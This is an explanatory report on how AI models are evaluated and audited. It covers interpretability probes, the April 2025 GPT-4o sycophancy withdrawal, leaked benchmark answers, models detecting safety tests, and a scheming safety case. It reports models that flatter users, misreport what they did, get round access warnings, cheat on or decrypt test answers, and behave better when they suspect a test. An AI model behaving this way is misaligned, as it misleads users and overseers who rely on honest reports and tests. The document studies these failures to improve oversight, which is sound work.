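The probe's score may also be too high. A doctor wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of them contained one. A classifier that ignored the medical content and only recognised which half a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. Some of the probe's success may have come from this difference, as with the X-ray models that recognised hospitals. The study gives reasonable evidence that the model's activations contained information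 it did not use in its answers, but the 53-point figure is a poor measure of how much.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while a model was running. They used Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, which has internal components for named medical concepts.

| Change to the activations | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
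| Steerling: concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift towards successful cases, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: shift towards successful cases, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing concepts linked to the hazard worked no better than changing random ones. The sparse autoencoder had identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels seen in successful cases changed no outcomes. The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards, but only at the highest strength tested. At a tenth of that strength, it lost as many detections as it gained.

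The study covered only one medical task and two small models, and the researchers had to train their own sparse autoencoder on only 400 cases, so better tools might do more. But the results agree with a benchmark cited in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), in which rewriting the prompt or training the model further often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internals. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which wouldn't require knowing how to repair the model.

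### How much an auditor can conclude from inspection

Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, consider inspection useful for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. Their main example is the sleeper agents. For auditing a model before release, they recommend combining behavioural tests, probes and automated auditing agents. They add that tools such as activation oracles have not yet clearly improved the auditing agents' performance.

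The amount of computing required is one obstacle to inspecting a model's internals. Probes need little computing but give only a coarse picture. Tracing a model's computations in detail shows more, but preparing the tools for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger.

Auditors may also become too confident after a partial search. Suppose a team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to deception, finds none that cause it, and declares the model safe. The team could have missed a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding description. Many tools, including sparse autoencoders, build a simpler copy of some of the model's calculations. The copy may reproduce the model's activations through different calculations, so failing to find a mechanism in the copy does not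 prove that the model lacks it.

Even a thorough explanation of a very small network can turn out to be incomplete, and nobody has explained a large language model in nearly as much detail. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn a type of algebra called group operations. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations had missed something.

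Barez and colleagues suggest that if developers come to rely on inspection, models might also learn to spread or disguise their computations in ways that the tools miss. They do not claim that this has happened. They note that researchers disagree about whether inspection will always be necessary, since better training might eventually prevent many of the faults that inspection now helps to find.

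For now, they want auditors to state exactly how much of a model they examined. An auditor who has checked the tenth of a model's components that seem most relevant can report finding no mechanism for deception in those components, but not that the whole model has none.

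## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and a withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. It was visible in ordinary replies, unlike the deliberately hidden faults that auditors struggle to find, and users complained almost at once. OpenAI's checks before the release had nevertheless given mostly good results.

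In the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the May account, the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

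### How training came to reward flattery

In the last stage of training, a model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

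A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a hopeless business idea. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, but users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid replies and 90% of flattering ones. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is

(1 − w) × main score + w × share of thumbs-up

This comes to 0.8 − 0.2w for the candid reply and 0.6 + 0.3w for the flattering one, so training favours candour when w is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above. If three changes each have the same effect as raising w by 0.15, the candid reply stays ahead after any two of them but falls behind after all three. A company that tested each change separately would see no switch to flattery.

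Developers train preference models to predict which reply people will like better, and use them to score other models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that preference models reward sycophantic replies.

### What the checks showed

OpenAI used four kinds of check before releasing an update:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
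|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on tests by experts | How the model feels to talk to | Some thought it slightly off |

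The safety result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving new versions to some users but not others. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day.

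The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the team's warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

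OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no measurement of flattery to counter the trial's figures.

### What a trial with users can show

A/B tests are useful because they compare versions in actual use. But defenders of opaque medical AI want trials that measure patients' health, and OpenAI measured whether people liked the replies and came back. Ratings were also part of the reward in training, so the trial partly confirmed that training had increased what it rewarded. In the example above, switching from candid to flattering replies raises approval from 60% to 90%. A larger trial would have estimated that rise more precisely without revealing that anything was wrong.

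An average can also rise while some users have a much worse experience. If approval goes from 70% to 74% among 95% of users and from 70% to 20% among the rest, the overall figure rises to 71.3%. People at serious risk may make up much less than 5% of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and they might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that encouraged a delusion. Some harm may also appear only after a short trial has ended. In its April account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

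### Tested badly or not tested at all

Epic had tested its sepsis model badly, but outside researchers could correct its accuracy figure by counting differently. OpenAI had no such figure for sycophancy because none of its release tests specifically measured it. Good results in maths or safety could not make up for this, however many prompts those tests covered. Participants in the trial with users had presumably received flattering replies, but the trial's measures counted those replies as successes.

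OpenAI could have foreseen the need to test for flattery. Its Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Someone who compared the Model Spec with the list of release tests could have noticed that a sycophancy test was missing, even without access to the model.

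### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It also committed to blocking releases based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to let users opt in to early trials to give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

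Restoring the previous version did not completely remove the problem. The Times reported that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it can hardly account for most of these cases.

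### How researchers measure flattery

A common way to test for sycophancy is to have a user push back against a correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, generated 3,000 conversations in which a user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. The user then objects, using one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study writes the next reply. Another language model labels whether that reply gives in. A person checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 88.

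Users are sometimes right when they object, so a pushback test should include correct objections. Otherwise, a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) mentions a benchmark that separates progressive sycophancy, where giving in leads the model to the right answer, from regressive sycophancy, where it leads to a wrong one.

OpenAI's own test uses conversations that resemble real ones and scores how sycophantic the replies are. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report for the models released that August, gives these results (lower scores are better):

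| Model | Score on fixed prompts | Change in sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | |

OpenAI called the figures from live use preliminary, and it had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that less blatant flattery was a large improvement but worried that such training would eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. The results from live use make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the test prompts, but they would not reveal flattery too subtle for the grader to recognise. Psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it flatters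 less.

OpenAI has since concentrated on the harm flattery can do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance with that update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users held long conversations, adapting to the model's replies, and graders checked every reply instead of only the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The card's main chapters on safety and alignment have no section headed sycophancy.

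A company that can measure flattery well still has to decide how much it matters. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex that October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that the company did so because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

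Zeff (2026) interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Jain said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

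OpenAI already had tests for both kinds of behaviour. In one test from the GPT-6 Astra card, the model gets a task that needs an unavailable search tool, and graders count how often it fails to admit that the tool is missing. In another, where the model meets a barrier such as an access warning, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. With tests like these, a decline in the next model appears as a worse score, which is easier to act on than a tester's feeling that something is wrong.

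The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra relied on behavioural tests to reveal bad behaviour, which is what they do best. The decision doesn't show that OpenAI would now catch a fault it had never thought to measure. OpenAI cautioned in the GPT-6 Astra card that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

### Whether inspection would have caught the flattery

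Several studies have found signs of sycophancy in the activations of smaller models. Baez and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a model had given in to a false claim or had dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They then tested each probe on both kinds of sycophancy:

| Model | Probe trained on | AUC for false claims | AUC for opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
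| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Llama, a probe that detected one kind well was much worse at detecting the other. A probe trained on both reached 0.92 on each, so an auditor who knows about both kinds can cover them. Praise may need its own probe. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent sycophantic praise, sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement separately, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken one without affecting the others. A probe for agreement might therefore have missed some of the extravagant praise that GPT-4o's users complained about.

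OpenAI could probably have built a probe for sycophancy in April 2025, but somebody would first have had to decide to look for it and collect labelled examples. Anyone who had done that could have graded the model's replies directly. Baez and colleagues' probes read the activations at the end of a finished reply, when a reader can already see the flattery. A probe might have been cheaper than grading for millions of conversations, but it wasn't necessary for finding the fault.

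Inspection might be more useful for repair. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a model's average activations on honest answers from its average on sycophantic ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector v. Researchers then replace an activation h with

h + αv

where a negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy. With separate vectors for the two kinds, Baez and colleagues reduced Llama's rate of giving in to 9% for false claims and 7% for opinions. A single combined vector got no lower than 11% and 14%.

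Such control is not always possible. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to locate sycophancy in several parts of a model, but steering worked only in a small share of the attention heads, the components that carry information between words. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no direction that its tests could confirm as controlling whether a model gives in under pressure. OpenAI reduced much of the harm in one night by rewriting the system prompt, though it later noted that further training has a stronger effect.

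An auditor would probably have learned more from knowing how OpenAI trained the update than from reading its weights. Anyone who knew that OpenAI had begun using users' ratings as a reward, and who had read Sharma and colleagues' work, had good reason to test for flattery before the release.

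## Language models that have seen the test or can tell they are being tested

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update because it had no test for flattery. Even a company with a suitable test can get a score that is a poor guide to what the model will do in use. The model may have seen the answers during training, which is called contamination, or it may recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

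### A coding test with leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of how well AI models fix software bugs. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

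OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers on each problem, and removed those that seemed unfair. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

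The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The other seven had various faults.

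Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the set. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best result. This ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and because it audited only problems that o3 had struggled with.

Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these problems required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting, information that appears in the project's public release notes.

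A made-up example shows what leaked answers do to a score. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems it has never met and 95% of those whose repairs it saw in training. If a share c of the test has leaked, its expected score is

0.95c + 0.60(1 − c)

The score is 60% with no leaks and 81% when c is 0.6. A much better model that had seen none of the problems might also score 81%. A buyer who doesn't know c cannot tell the two models apart by their scores, and a larger test with the same share of leaked problems would not help.

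OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a SWE-bench Verified problem were more likely to solve it, because they had been exposed to details that the description left out. It stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

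### How developers look for leaks

To find out how extensive the leaks were, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three other models about every problem in the set. It gave GPT-5 the official fix for each problem and 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. After each turn, another AI model rated how much specific detail had emerged. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people read the clearest cases.

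All three models reproduced parts of some problems or repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and repair from its identification number alone.

Such exact recall is strong evidence that a model has seen the test, since it is very unlikely to guess a programmer's comment. A failure to recall is much weaker evidence that it has not, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The method also does not measure how many points the leaks added to a score. To measure that, a developer would need new problems of equal difficulty, which is hard to establish.

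Developers also try to keep tests out of the training data. Test makers can protect their files with a password, or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove any document containing it. Canary strings work only if every developer filters carefully.

OpenAI now reports results on the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of search also found leaks there, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI also recommends tests that experts write in private, such as its own GDPval, in which trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. Private tests cost more to produce, and outsiders can't check them for flaws as they could with SWE-bench Verified.

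### Answers within reach during the test

Some models can find the answers while taking the test. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web, but the test's answers have leaked there through papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models using search tools to look up benchmark answers.

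An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting these attempts as successes makes the score partly a measure of skill at finding loopholes, while counting them as failures may make the model look less able than it is.

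### How well models recognise a test

Claude Opus 4.6 could find the answers to BrowseComp because it had recognised the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models recognise tests. They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note that the earlier study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best AUC rose to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task. For their own benchmark, they collected 746 transcripts and asked 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about each one. A transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test. They selected the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well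 for one could do little better than chance for another.

The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best:

| Company | AUC of oldest model tested | AUC of newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 here and 0.83 in the 2025 study, so results from different sets of transcripts are not comparable. The trend within a single study is better evidence that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested, although Anthropic's figures go from an older, small model to a newer, large one.

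Some of the models' apparent skill at telling tests from real use may come from recognizing writing style. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. Which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. If the real conversations come mostly from one company's models, a judge can partly separate them from tests by style, as the X-ray networks told hospitals apart. Li and colleagues developed a correction that removes some of this effect.

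The benchmark also asks the model directly whether it is being tested, which may prompt a suspicion it would not otherwise have had. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Other researchers count how often models mention on their own, in their written reasoning, that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are lower limits, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

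Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a statement that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, identified the source as Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of evaluation awareness.

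Models can learn to detect tests without developers intending it. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation during training meant to improve their capabilities. Ordinary training may encourage a model to look for signs of a test, because it can earn more reward by predicting how its answer will be graded.

### When recognition changes behaviour

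Recognition distorts a safety test only if the model then acts differently. Let d be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and f the share of real conversations in which it wrongly suspects one. It misbehaves at rate b when it is suspicious and at rate u when it is not. If the test cases are otherwise like real use, the true rate of misbehaviour exceeds the measured one by

(d − f)(u − b)

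Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations, and misbehaves 1% of the time when suspicious and 6% when not. It will misbehave in 1.5% of tests and 5.5% of real conversations. If suspicion didn't change its behaviour, the two rates would be equal however well it recognised tests. In its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should act, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

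EvalDetectBench addresses only the first factor. Researchers can estimate the second only by changing what a model believes about its situation or by comparing tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did both at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which a model working on its own runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were.

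Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, improving them when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may proceed despite a warning that would stop it in real use.

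A small experiment on newer models suggests that tests can make the more worrying error of showing a model as better behaved than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

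This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The added sentence revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test, and that kind of information made a difference in their experiment. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But it shows how a low cheating rate on recognisable tests could mislead. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other test settings, yet it did cheat on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark.

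In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder. OpenAI also monitors models in training and in internal use, and runs AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The summary gives no figures, so Hsu and Arnesen's study is the better guide to the size and direction of the effect in OpenAI's models.

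Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests after discounting signs that the systems were not simulated.

### A safety case that rests on failed tests

Evaluation awareness matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model did not have the two together, which is enough to rule out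 such harm if both are necessary.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests. But they judged that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured essentially one ability. They also objected that the safety claim was about what the model could do, while the tests showed only what it had done on particular tasks.

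They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in ways that matter when people use it. They based these ratings on whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish numbers because they considered them too subjective, but an invented example shows the reasoning.

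Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it would fail a test 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, then after one failure the assessor should be 95% confident that the model lacks the ability. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because it held back or because the test gave it too little help, the assessor should be only 66% confident.

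More tests help if they are independent. In the second case, 11 independent failures would put the odds at about 1,800 to one that the model lacks the ability. If nine of the tests effectively count as one, there are only three independent results, and the odds are about eight to one. Even those odds are too high if the model was deliberately holding back, because it would probably do so on every test. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

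The tests were supposed to determine whether the model has situational awareness. A defender therefore can't assume it lacks that awareness in order to argue that it could not tell when to hold back.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, although nobody was hiding anything. That was an accident, so it is weak evidence about how a scheming model would behave, but it shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single very damaging change. The reviewers also wanted the case to specify when it would expire, because it relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are working to improve.

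Barrett and colleagues concluded that behavioural tests of an opaque model are not enough to support a decision with such high stakes, which is also the lesson of aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. They asked for evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models, and added that the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not specific to DeepMind.

### More realistic tests

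One response is to make tests harder to tell from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) spends extra computation on each scenario and runs the model inside the kind of software used in deployment. A person rated how strongly the model seemed to be aware that it was in a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.62 to 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.22 to 0.06 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two lower averages come from only three and four transcripts, so they show little more than the direction of the change. Someone reading transcripts will also miss any suspicion the model doesn't express.

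Evaluators can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, the company takes recent user conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. These conversations include situations that no tester thought to invent. OpenAI tried the method before releasing GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

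The reused conversations still contain the old model's earlier replies. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, and the original writer's identity affected the scores about as much as before. The method is harder to apply to models that work with files and other software, because the tester has to reconstruct everything the model would have found there. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators usually cannot get user conversations, because they are private, and has explored whether public conversations could be used instead.

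Companies can also build tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into tests. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, a link that contamination and evaluation awareness can break. However, such tests cover only the types of failure that somebody has noticed.

### Reading and altering signs of recognition

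Karvonen and colleagues thought auditors most needed to inspect a model's internals to answer questions such as whether it behaved well because it had recognised a test. Li and colleagues describe several studies that looked for such recognition in models' activations. In 2025, Jord Nguyen and colleagues trained simple probes that could detect it in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. Another team found that signals of test recognition grew predictably with model size across four families of open models.

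Anthropic also tested whether such signals affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The company identified features that had become more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing one of these, a feature for fake or suspicious content, made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This suggests that part of its good behaviour in the tests depended on recognising them.

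The experiment lets evaluators estimate how the model would behave in the same situation if it were less suspicious, which ordinary testing cannot do. The estimate could be too pessimistic, however, because a model may need to recognise suspicious content to refuse a fraudulent request from a real user. Turning the feature down could therefore cause misbehaviour that has nothing to do with tests.

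Anthropic has since used its interpretability tools to look for test awareness across whole audits. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the report gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The 43% could include some choices that made the model look safer than it is and others that made it look worse. To tell these apart, Anthropic could repeat the audits with the internal signs suppressed and compare how often the model misbehaves with and without them.

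## What laws and outside evaluators ask for: test results or access

Anthropic measured the signs of test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2, and only people with access to the model's activations can repeat the measurement. Laws and contracts determine how much anyone other than the developer can check. European and US regulators rely mostly on test results that the developer supplies. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

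### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Konrad and colleagues point out that the Act governs these systems through duties about their use, such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring.

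As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A company so has to check the current consolidated text to see whether the duties already apply to its system.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to test a system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. The railway in the first example did this when it fixed a pass mark of 95% before running its test. Setting the threshold first stops a provider from choosing one to fit the score. But the Act gives no figures, so a provider can still choose an easy threshold. For most of the listed purposes, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

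Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The declared figure can still mislead a hospital that doesn't know how the condition was defined. Epic and the Michigan researchers, for example, reported different AUCs partly because they defined sepsis differently.

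Article 15 also covers data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, for example to plant a trigger. Accuracy figures do little to reveal a trigger that never appears in the test. A provider could reduce the risk without reading the model's weights by controlling who can change the training data.

### Whether the Act requires an explanation

None of these duties requires a provider to explain how a trained model's weights produce its outputs. The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, main design choices and what it is meant to optimise, all of which an engineer can write without knowing what the network learned. Article 13 also requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

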